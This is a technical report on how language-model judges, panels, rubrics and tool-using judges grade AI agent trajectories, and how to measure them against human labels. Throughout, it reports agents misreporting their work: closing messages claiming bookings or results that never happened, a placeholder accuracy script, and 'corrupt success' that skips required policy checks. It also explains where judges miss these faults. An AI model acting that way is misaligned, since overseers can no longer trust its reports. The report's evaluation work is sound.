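# Judge panels, rubrics and tool-using judges for grading AI agent trajectories

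## What a trajectory judge does and three ways to make it more reliable

A trajectory judge is a language model, or a system built around one, that examines the record of an AI agent's work and decides whether the agent did what its user wanted. Developers use these judges to compare agents and to produce the reward used to train new ones. Human experts can do the same job, but they are slow and expensive. Their reconciled verdicts, called gold labels, are the standard a judge has to match. A judge makes a false pass when it accepts work that does not meet the requirement, and a false fail when it rejects work that does.

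The agent is a language model that acts through tools. A program around it, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the harness, processes the inputs, manages the model's tool calls and returns the results, usually over many rounds. The trajectory is the full record: the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. The workspace is what the agent leaves behind, such as files, database records or the state of an application. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) logged coding agents this way, recording the agent's stated thought, its action and the environment's response at each step. In one entry, an agent tries to create a file and the Python interpreter returns an error because the file already exists.

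### Why a final answer or a test often cannot settle the matter

The final answer is the agent's own account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the agent's account differs from the actual result, using 9,876 simulated customer-service runs for which a program had compared the final state with the correct one. Among the failed runs, 45% in the airline domain and 48% in the retail domain ended with the agent claiming an action that had not happened. The share was only 3% in a telecom domain where the simulated customer could check the state independently, but with only one such domain it is hard to know whether the checking explains the difference.

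A test script avoids this problem, and it is fast, cheap and reproducible when someone can specify the correct end state in advance. But it covers only what its author foresaw. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for it at one particular path, so a correct solution saved elsewhere fails. Tests can also pass incorrect work. In a sample run that Zhuge and colleagues reproduce, an agent building an object detector wrote an evaluation script that sets the accuracy score to 0.0, with a comment that a real calculation should replace it. A test that only checked for the results file would pass this.

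An agent can reach the correct end state by breaking the required procedure, for instance by skipping a policy check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". When success also required following the procedure, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and a Mistral model's fell from 0.68 to 0.16. A language-model judge found most of the violations, which is a little circular, but the researchers manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in their validation set and confirmed 92 to 95% of the judge's findings.

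### The single-call judge and its errors

The simplest judge reads a fixed text once and gives a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being judged, C is the accompanying context (criteria, reference answers, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. A typical prompt, from the judge benchmark *AJ-Bench* (2026), contains the instruction and the trajectory. It tells the model to be impartial, look for errors, and give an explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE, but doesn't require it to check any particular part of the work.

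Such a judge tends to accept the agent's own report. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges for web agents, describes an agent that opened the wrong product page but identified the product as the right one in its reasoning, and the judge accepted that reasoning. Another agent failed several times to apply a filter and then declared success. Advani's larger-scale results suggest the same tendency. He asked five models to separate false claims of success from real successes and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspect than a random real one (0.5 is guessing). The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, using a prompt that removed the agent's closing message. The judges also rated failed runs as much worse when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score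 higher.

A judge sometimes misses evidence that is in the log. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, scripted correct six-step runs, and planted a single fault in copies of them. One type of fault issues a refund without the eligibility check but leaves the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that was given every step but told to judge only the reply flagged faults of this type 69 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. These logs were short, but real ones can be longer than a model can read at once, so a developer must cut part of them. Zhuge and colleagues found that cutting the end did the most harm, since the end shows the final state of the work.

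A judge can also mistake partial work for complete work. *AgentRewardBench* reports runs in which the agent and the judge missed the same detail of the instruction. A judge that forms one overall impression doesn't have to check each request separately, so it can overlook one that the agent didn't carry out.

The remaining error arises because the decisive fact may be missing from the text, however closely the judge reads it. When Mohammadi showed the judge only the request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four types that leave the reply unchanged. These rates don't show partial detection, because the clean originals gave the judge identical inputs and it flagged them equally often.

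### DevAI task 51

The running example is task 51 of DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks that Zhuge and colleagues wrote to test coding agents and the judges that grade them. The user asks for a script, based on the blog post "Hidden in Plain Sight", that generates pictures with hidden text. DevAI breaks the request into three requirements, each depending on the one before.

| Requirement | What it asks | Depends on | What would settle it |
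|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Follow the blog post to set up the script in `src/visualize.py` | nothing | The script, read against the post |
| R1 | Images of 1080p resolution, saved in `results/` | R0 | The pixel dimensions of the saved files |
| R2 | Control images that embed the text "FUTURE", saved in `results/` | R1 | The images themselves |

The user also asks the agent to verify manually that the hidden text is there, and no requirement covers this. Zhuge and colleagues chose requirements that a solved task must satisfy, but meeting them all does not guarantee that the task is solved. R2 is also ambiguous. In this kind of image generation, a "control image" is usually the guide picture that steers the generator, so a plain picture of the word might satisfy R2 as written even if nothing is hidden.

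Suppose an agent writes the script, saves some images at 768 by 768 pixels, and says in its closing message that it produced 1080p images with FUTURE hidden in them. A single-call judge that relies on that message would wrongly pass the run.

A panel sends the same trajectory to several different models and combines their verdicts. This helps when the evidence is in the log, since one model may miss a line that sets the size to 768 while two others catch it. A panel can't help if the script relies on the generator's default size and the number never appears in the log, because every model would be guessing.

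A rubric turns the three requirements into three yes-or-no questions. The question for R1 prompts the judge to look for an image size, so the judge is much more likely to find the line with 768 in it. If the log has no such line, the question at least makes the missing evidence apparent, and the designer can have the judge treat "no evidence" as a fail.

A tool-using judge opens `results/`, reads each file's width and height, and looks at the images. Zhuge and colleagues built a judge that works roughly this way. It maps the project, locates the files that a requirement refers to, reads them (including images), and decides whether the requirement is satisfied. The choice of tool matters for R1 because an image library returns exact dimensions, while a vision model is unreliable at counting pixels. R2 is harder to check even with the file open, because hidden words often show up only in a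 small or blurred copy of the image, so FUTURE may be present even if the judge doesn't see it.

### Which error each design removes

Repeated voting means asking one model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. It removes sampling noise, the variation between runs, but does little when the model makes the same mistake every time. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote of three samples caught 84% of all faults and cost more than a single run with the randomness turned off, which caught 86%. The single-run judge tended to miss the same faults repeatedly. Of four invented promises that Mohammadi added to the agent's replies, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports that several judge runs improve reliability, so some settings do have noise to remove. It adds that a judge seeing only the trajectory cannot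 tell whether a database changed if the trajectory does not show the change.

A panel of different models can also remove some of the errors peculiar to one model. For example, *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes a judge that is too harsh on length, which another judge may offset. Much of the work in that review concerns the quality of written answers, so it is indirect evidence for agent work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a more direct reason to change the model and not just the prompt. It tested five judging methods, all using the same underlying model, on 931 phone-agent trajectories and separated out the cases that at least four of the five got wrong. It attributes these errors to the underlying model, so a panel of five prompts to that model would keep most of them. A second model might remove some if it does not share the weakness.

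Decomposition keeps a judge from overlooking requirements. Mohammadi's comparison supports the general idea, since the same model with the same log did better when it had to check each step, though steps are not rubric items. Advani's results are evidence against it. He gave his judges a checklist of five completion criteria, and the best score was 0.576, the same as without the checklist. Adding the full task specification did not raise it either. His checklist was part of a single prompt that asked for one overall verdict, which is weaker than asking a separate question about each requirement. Still, his results suggest that giving a model a list of criteria does not ensure that it applies them.

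Missing evidence causes the only kind of error that requires tools to fix. If a faulty run and a correct run look identical in the text a judge receives, the judge's verdicts on the two have the same distribution. Mohammadi makes this argument for a single judge that sees only the request and the reply, but it also holds for any number of judges and questions, as long as every judge sees only the same text. It no longer applies once a judge can query the database or open the folder.

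### Scoring, replicating and checking

The survey by You and colleagues distinguishes judges that score a fixed context from judges that carry out checks and use the results. Taking a vote among independent overall verdicts still counts as scoring a fixed context, even if each copy of the model has a different persona, because every copy judges the same material. The survey describes the second kind of judge as a loop. From its current state s_t, the judge takes an action a_t, receives an observation o_t, and updates its state to s_{t+1}. It draws its verdict ŷ = g(s_T) from the final state. The order of the checks can be fixed in advance or depend on earlier results. Writing a plan without executing it does not count as carrying out checks.

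On task 51, having three models vote on the whole trajectory is replication, and opening the images is a check. Whether using the rubric counts as a check depends on how it is applied. If the three requirements are pasted into a single prompt, they are just more context, part of C. If a separate call verifies each requirement and a later step combines the answers, the survey counts the procedure as checking, even when every call reads the same log. It also counts judges that revise their verdicts after reading one another's critiques. Its "Agent-as-a-Judge" is therefore broader than "tool-using judge" in this report, which requires the judge to gather its own evidence. Under the survey's definition, a call that asks only about R1 can qualify as a check even if the log it reads doesn't give the image size.

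Tools should help less when the text already contains everything the judge needs, and the survey's comparison of published and reproduced scores is compatible with that. On benchmarks that ask a judge to choose between two fixed responses, agentic judges did not consistently outperform ordinary reasoning models. Only one agentic judge clearly beat the ordinary models on RM-Bench, and on JudgeBench the best ordinary model scored slightly higher than the best agentic judge, at 67.7% against 66.7%. This is a loose test because the systems also differ in their underlying models and training.

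These designs can also be combined. Zhuge and colleagues' judge already uses tools on one requirement at a time, and several such judges could form a panel. But each added check can also fail. The failures that You and colleagues list include plans that target the wrong claim, weak retrieved evidence and misread tool results. For example, if a tool-using judge opens an image left over from an earlier attempt at task 51, it will return the wrong verdict even though it measures the image correctly.

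## Measuring a judge against human labels

Before relying on a judge, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong and whether it tends to grade too leniently or too strictly. People label a sample of trajectories, the judge grades the same sample, and the developer compares the two sets of verdicts.

### Collecting the gold labels

The sample should resemble the runs that the judge will grade. It should include tasks of varying difficulty and runs from several agents, because one agent may describe its failures more persuasively than another. *AgentRewardBench*, for example, contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering 351 web tasks from five benchmarks. The sample should also include long runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using agents, found that judges perform worse as trajectories get longer.

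At least two people should label each trajectory independently and then discuss the cases where they differ. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, two to four annotators labelled each phone run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. *AgentRewardBench* used a second annotator only for the GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, where the two annotators agreed on 89.3%. When each run gets only one label, some mistakes go uncorrected. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and judged eight of them to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot.

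The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict, since it could sway them. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), a study of agent memory, also hid which method had produced each run. Deciding what evidence to give the annotators is harder. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, gave three experts exactly the information its judge receives, so that differences in evidence could not cause disagreement. But then neither the experts nor the judge can catch errors that this information doesn't reveal. On task 51, annotators who read only the log would also have to guess the image size. If the gold label is meant to record whether the agent did the work, they need to open the `results/` folder.

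When successes are rare, a random sample contains few of them. *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for computer-use agents, therefore sampled 30 runs that its judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected for each of 16 applications. The researchers then weighted the results by the judge's real acceptance rate so that the agreement figure wouldn't reflect the artificial even split. A sample needs both groups to measure both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human reviews of judges' critiques, annotators looked only at trajectories in which a judge had flagged an error. This saves labour and shows how often the flags are right, but it can't show how many faulty runs the judges failed to flag.

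Dropping the trajectories on which people disagree can make a judge look better than it is. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits, compared its judge with five annotators on 100 trajectories. The judge cleared 17 of the 26 trajectories that the majority found acceptable (65%), and 10 of the 11 that all five found acceptable (91%). The experts who labelled DevAI also disagreed among themselves, so a judge's score is easier to interpret next to the annotators' agreement with each other.

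### What the scores measure

Suppose people label 150 trajectories and find that 50 succeeded. A judge then grades the same 150. The table of its right and wrong verdicts, called a confusion matrix, looks like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: success | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Humans: failure | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The judge made 15 false passes and 5 false fails. The common scores all come from these four cells:

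| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of all runs on which judge and humans agree | 130/150 = 87% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that are real successes | 45/60 = 75% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of real successes that the judge passes | 45/50 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of real failures that the judge fails | 85/100 = 85% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |
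| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.71 |

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the humans would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Here the humans pass 33% of the runs and the judge passes 40%, so by chance both would pass 13% and both would fail 40%. Chance agreement is therefore 53%, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.71. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means agreement is perfect.

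Raw agreement can be high for a useless judge. If agents meet only 20% of the requirements, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with the humans 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 0% on satisfied requirements and 100% on unsatisfied ones, and its kappa is 0.

F1 has the opposite weakness. On data with equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Mohammadi found that an 8-billion-parameter judge meant to flag faulty runs flagged 397 of 400, including all 100 clean ones. Its F1 was still 0.852 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

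Precision also depends on how common successes are. The judge in the table has a precision of 75% when a third of the runs succeed. If only 5% succeeded, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 24%. Small samples add to the problem because they leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If it were 3.6% and 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

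Kappa also depends on the share of cases that are satisfied. If a judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of cases and says "yes" as often as the humans do, kappa is 0.80 when half the cases are satisfied and 0.44 when 90% are. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports a lower kappa for rubric items than for whole tasks despite similar accuracy, and attributes this to 67% of the items being satisfied.

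Item-level and trajectory-level results should therefore be reported separately. A second reason to separate them is that the same item-level accuracy can produce many false fails on whole tasks but very few false passes when the agent fails every item. Suppose a judge is right on each item 90% of the time and its errors are independent. If an agent completes task 51 perfectly, the judge will pass all three requirements only 73% of the time. If the agent fails all three, the judge will pass them all once in a thousand runs.

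Which score matters most depends on how the judge is used. The phone-agent study compared 30 combinations of judging method and model. Balanced accuracy best predicted how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones, F1 was slightly better at predicting whether the judge ranked the agents correctly, and precision predicted neither. Someone using a judge to select successful runs for training may still care most about precision, which is why *AgentRewardBench* makes it the main score.

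### Correcting a reported success rate

If a judge passes 40% of an agent's runs, the agent's true success rate is probably not 40%. The observed rate includes the successes that the judge recognised and the failures that it wrongly passed:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

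true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 40% of trajectories, the estimated true success rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Of the 40 percentage points, 30 are correct passes and 10 are false passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. For this judge, false passes and false failures cancel out at a true success rate of 60%.

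The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of runs and its sensitivity and specificity were estimated from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. Suppose the judge passes 400 of 1,000 new runs. Ignoring its errors would give a 95% interval of 37% to 43%, which doesn't contain the corrected estimate. With error rates estimated from the 150 labelled runs above, the formula gives 25% to 42%. Grading more runs would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number the interval would be 26% to 41%. More labels would help, especially on failed runs, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity. The formula also treats the 150 labels as independent, so the interval would need to be wider if they were 150 rubric items from only 50 runs, because items from the same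 run are not independent.

In this example, the correction does not improve on the human labels alone, provided the 150 runs are a random draw from the same population. The humans found 50 successes in 150 runs, which on its own gives an interval of about 26% to 41%. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the human success rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rate on the large set and on the labelled one. Here it would narrow the interval to roughly 28% to 39%. In simulations reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ also held up better than the older correction when the judge was poor.

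The older correction is useful when the labels come from one agent and the developer wants to measure another, because the two agents can have different success rates. However, the judge must make errors at the same rates on both. If the second agent writes more convincing reports, for example, the judge's specificity on its runs might fall to 0.75. With a true success rate that is also 33%, the judge would pass 47% of those runs, and the correction with the old specificity would return 42%. The formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, so the weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies a mismatch like this.

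A judge's error rates can differ between agents. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge in *AgentRewardBench* gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 52.6% and the GPT-4o agent 50.0%, while the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%. If a judge is better than guessing and has the same error rates for both agents, it can reverse their order only by chance. Fiedler found that a reversal can also occur after correction. On multiple-choice biology questions, correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The safest approach is to label some runs from every agent in the comparison.

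A software change can also make old error rates obsolete. Mohammadi reran two judges on a newer version of the program serving the model. The judge that sees only the request and the final reply gave the same decision as before on 289 of 400 trajectories, compared with 392 for the judge that checks every step.

### Where single-call judges stand on agent trajectories

*AgentRewardBench* tested 12 judges in 2025. The most precise, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected more than four in ten successful runs. One rule rejected a correct full-sentence answer because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

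Newer models make fewer false passes but reject more good work. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 292 of these trajectories. Their precision was between 77% and 89%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. These results aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 figures because the sample and prompts differ.

Some of this strictness may come from the cut-off a judge uses between pass and fail. Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing any text. Two of them were almost equally good at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with AUROC scores of 0.895 and 0.887. Yet at a cut-off of 0.5, the first had 87.5% precision and 53.3% recall, while the second had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall. A developer with labelled data could adjust the cut-off to suit the use. The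 generative judges had AUROC scores between 0.87 and 0.93, so their low recall doesn't mean they can't tell good runs from bad ones.

For phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found judge accuracies from 76% to 91% on data with nearly equal numbers of successes and failures. Whether judges tended to wrongly pass or wrongly fail agents depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 cases that at least four of five methods got wrong were false passes, while with GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such cases were false fails. Changing the judge moved agents up to 13 places in the rankings.

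Projects that check their own judges often report higher figures. *CUA-Universe* reports 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 after reweighting, and *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* reports 92% to 96% agreement, with kappas from 0.72 to 0.88. These audits are careful, but each covers only the project's own tasks, and agreement can vary even within one project. *Hippo* (2026), a method for agents that learn from past runs, uses a judge to identify successes that were due to luck. The judge matched every retained human label on a shopping site and a forum, but only 84.6% on a map site. A high average on another project's benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will match human labels on a new kind of task.

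### Planting errors in good trajectories

A labelled sample may contain few examples of a particular error, but a developer can create more by editing correct trajectories, as Mohammadi did with the support-desk runs. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes nine such edits for agent trajectories, including inserting a call to an undefined tool, changing or removing an argument, altering a tool's result and cutting the run off halfway. Another edit repeats steps to make the damaged version longer, so a judge that prefers it may be rewarding length. The judge compares the original with the damaged version in both orders and should choose the original each time.

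KC reports no results for agent trajectories. On English text answers, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the original 81.5% of the time, but it made the same choice in both orders for only 63% of the items. The test used ten reference answers per language, and some gaps in the text don't match the results table, so the method is more useful than the numbers. Other studies suggest that the length test is worth running. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that judges often marked down efficient direct answers and rewarded unnecessary tool calls, and Advani reports that judges treated longer, more complex action sequences as evidence of success.

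In use, a judge usually sees one trajectory at a time, so a side-by-side comparison does not give its false-pass rate. Mohammadi had the judge grade each version separately and subtracted its flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the damaged copies. The difference was about zero for the judge with an F1 of 0.852.

The edits need checking. Removing a redundant step may do no harm, and a changed argument may contradict the tool result recorded after it, which gives the judge an extra clue. Mohammadi avoided the second problem by rerunning the edited calls, so that the results came from the environment.

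Planted errors can still be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi used a model to run the support agent for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. None of the planted early stops followed this pattern.

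## Splitting the goal into rubric items and adding the verdicts up

A rubric replaces one broad question about a run with several narrow ones, and a rule then combines the answers into a verdict or a score. The rule matters as much as the questions. For example, if a run must pass all ten items on a rubric, a judge that is right 95% of the time on each item, with independent errors, will reject about four in ten perfect runs.

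The method comes from grading written answers. In 2024, InFoBench split each instruction into yes-or-no questions and scored an answer by the share of questions it satisfied. TICK had a language model write such questions for each instruction, and CheckEval used them to grade general qualities such as fluency. Agent runs are harder to split because much of the evidence is in files and logs, and because later parts of a task often depend on earlier ones.

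### Writing the items

Each item should cover one condition. Requirement R1 of task 51 covers two, since the images must be 1080p and saved in `results/`. If an agent saves images of the wrong size in the right folder, the judge has to decide how to score a half-met requirement and may be too generous. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which examines the values that agents act on, three psychologists and a judge scored 1,080 rubric items on a scale of 0 to 2. The judge matched the psychologists exactly on 91.8% of the items. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2.

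The judge also needs evidence that can settle the item, and the rubric should record which items depend on others. Task 51 could be split like this:

| Item | Question | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does `src/visualize.py` follow the method in the blog post? | The script and the post | nothing |
| B | Does `results/` contain images that this script produced? | The folder and the run log | A |
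| C | Are those images 1,080 pixels high? | The pixel dimensions | B |
| D | Do they hide the text "FUTURE"? | The images | B |
| E | Did the agent open the images to check for the text? | The trajectory | B |

Item E covers the manual check that the user asked for but DevAI's requirements leave out. Item D depends on B but not on C, because an image of any size can hide text. If an agent writes a sound script and saves 768-pixel images that hide the text, but never opens them, it gets credit for one requirement out of three under DevAI's chain, since R1 fails and R2 depends on R1. Under the split rubric, it gets three items out of five. The task is incomplete either way, but the split rubric shows more precisely what is missing.

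A developer can test the items before using them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 software tasks whose graders must each pass such a test. The reference solution must satisfy every scored item. The untouched repository must fail every one, because an item that passes there would give an agent credit for doing nothing. For 35 of the tasks, the grader must also accept an alternative correct solution, which catches items that demand one particular implementation.

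### Flat checklists, dependency graphs and weighted trees

The simplest structure is a flat checklist. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, gives each item a weight, and the weights for a task add up to 1. The score is the total weight of the items the agent satisfied. Anyone can read the list and correct a single verdict without affecting the others. But a flat list can give credit for a result the agent reached in the wrong way. If the agent on task 51 downloaded a ready-made 1080p picture with FUTURE hidden in it, a judge that considered C and D separately might pass both.

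A dependency graph prevents this by counting an item only if the items it depends on are also satisfied. But a wrong verdict on one item can then affect the items that depend on it. Suppose a judge is right on each of DevAI's three requirements 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and the agent did everything correctly. R2 gets credit 95% of the time in a flat list but only 86% of the time (0.95³) in the chain, because a false fail on R0 or R1 also removes the credit for R2.

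Weighted trees suit much larger tasks. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and wrote the rubrics with the papers' authors. The top of each tree is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's contributions, and the leaves are single requirements that pass or fail. The researchers kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper. Each parent's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by importance rather than difficulty.

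Weights matter a lot in a rubric this large. Of the 1,963 leaves for the longest paper, 1,815 test whether some code ran and only 22 test whether the results match. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 would make up 1% of the score. A tree lets the rubric's writers give them more weight. It can also accidentally give a leaf very little weight, since a leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path. With three levels that each split evenly into four, a leaf counts for 1/64 of the score, or 1.6%.

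The PaperBench judge grades one leaf of the rubric tree at a time. Its input is the paper, the leaf's requirement, some of the preceding requirements and the most relevant files. The version built on o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83 against human labels on partial replications of five papers, compared with 0.49 for random answers. It cost about $66 per submission. Its F1 was highest on whether results matched (0.94) and lowest on whether the code implemented something correctly (0.72). The order of the leaves partly indicates which depend on which, but the tree doesn't record the exact dependencies. Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs as an improvement.

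Arranging items in a tree does not by itself make the total more accurate. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the items the same and changed only how they added up the scores. One judge model identified the better of two responses 73.2% of the time with a flat list and 72.6% with a tree. Another did so 73.0% of the time with a flat list and 71.3% with a tree.

When the judge used the tree to save work, by deciding which branches contained a problem and checking only those, it identified the exact set of violated items less often than when it checked every item separately. The largest drop, from 23.9% to 16.4%, came when the violations were spread over several branches. If the judge misses a problem at the branch level, it never checks the items below. Showing the judge each item with the headings above it worked better than the flat list in all six comparisons.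 These tests used written responses, but a judge of agent trajectories that skips branches would run the same risk. It seems best to keep the headings and check every item.

### How small the questions should be

A judge can grade the whole task, a milestone such as "the images exist", or a single step such as one command. To find out which works best, a researcher has to keep the trajectories fixed and change only what the judge grades.

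*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) comes close to this. Its annotators compared runs of the same task, and the researchers checked how often each judge preferred the same run as the annotators. A judge that gave one overall rating agreed with the annotators 61.3% of the time. A generic checklist did worse, at 56.9%, while TICK reached 69.1% and the paper's own checklist method 73.0%. The generic checklist's result fits Advani's finding that five general completion criteria did not help his judges. Splitting the goal into items seems to help when the items come from the task.

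Two studies of web agents also support using explicit rubric items. In *WebGym* (2026), a rubric raised the accuracy and precision of all three judge models tested on 80 human-labelled trajectories. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, reports a kappa of 0.79 between its item verdicts and human verdicts, compared with 0.51 for a judge that gave one verdict on the whole trajectory. But the whole-trajectory judge came from a different benchmark, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

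Judges detect some faults better when they score a single step and others better when they read the whole trajectory. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single faults in the work of research agents and had judges score the original and damaged versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so ties counted as failures. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.9% of the time when it scored the whole trajectory and 56.4% when it scored only the affected step. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 25.0% and 55.7% of the time. The step-level results are a best case, because the judges were given the affected step. In practice a judge would have to check every step, and each check could raise a false alarm. Judges that read the whole trajectory were also better at noticing shallow reflection and work that had drifted off topic.

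*iOSWorld* found the opposite for phone agents. A judge that looked at each screenshot separately agreed less with humans than one that read the whole trajectory, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.61, mainly because it was too lenient. It counted an item as satisfied if any screenshot showed evidence for it, so an agent that set an alarm and later deleted it could get credit for the alarm.

The two results are compatible because the judges were looking for different things. Questions about individual steps are better suited to catching forbidden or mistaken actions, since a single bad step can be enough to establish a fault. Questions about milestones or the final state are better suited to checking whether the agent did what the user asked, since a single good step can't establish that the task ended in the right state.

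The best size also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that scoring several general dimensions, instead of giving one overall score, helped every judge they compared on final reports but not on process faults. When judging single steps, Qwen3-32B fell from 34.3% to 21.4%, while GPT-5.4 barely changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that finer criteria help only if the judge can apply them reliably.

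A stronger judge may need less splitting. Starace and colleagues tried merging everything below the third level of a rubric into larger questions. On one submission, this cut the grading cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same score. They call the result preliminary and report other cases where merging worked badly.

### How much of the gain comes from splitting

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured the effect of splitting alongside two other ways to improve a judge. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a task and two trajectories and scores each trajectory on a 20-point scale. An ordinary judge would return the most likely score. This one averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. The final score of a trajectory τ on task x is

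R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of times the judge repeats the evaluation, and the innermost sum runs over the G possible scores, where φ(v_g) is the numerical value of the score v_g. The judge evaluates coding agents on three criteria, each with its own prompt: whether the trajectory meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

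The researchers tested the judge on 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Accuracy here is how often the judge scored a successful run above a failed one on the same task, so guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores (G from 1 to 20) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repetition (K from 1 to 16) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Splitting (one criterion to three) | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

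The gain from splitting is therefore between 1.9 and 3.1 percentage points, depending on which single criterion is the baseline. Some of this gain may come from averaging three scores instead of using one. A stricter test would compare the three criteria with one broad question asked three times. The gains in the table can't be added, because the two figures of 77.5% seem to describe the same setting, with 20 possible scores and 16 repetitions.

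Finer scores help mainly by removing ties. In one pair of runs, both agents sped up a database query, but only one properly checked that the new query returned the same results. An ordinary five-point judge gave the two runs the same score in 88 of 100 attempts and scored the correct run higher in the other 12. With averaging and a 20-point scale, the judge scored the correct run higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times.

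With all three changes in place, the judge chose among five GPT-5.5 runs per task and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing perfectly on every task would have given 92.1%. The gain is useful for selecting runs, but this test, like other side-by-side comparisons, doesn't measure the judge's false-pass rate.

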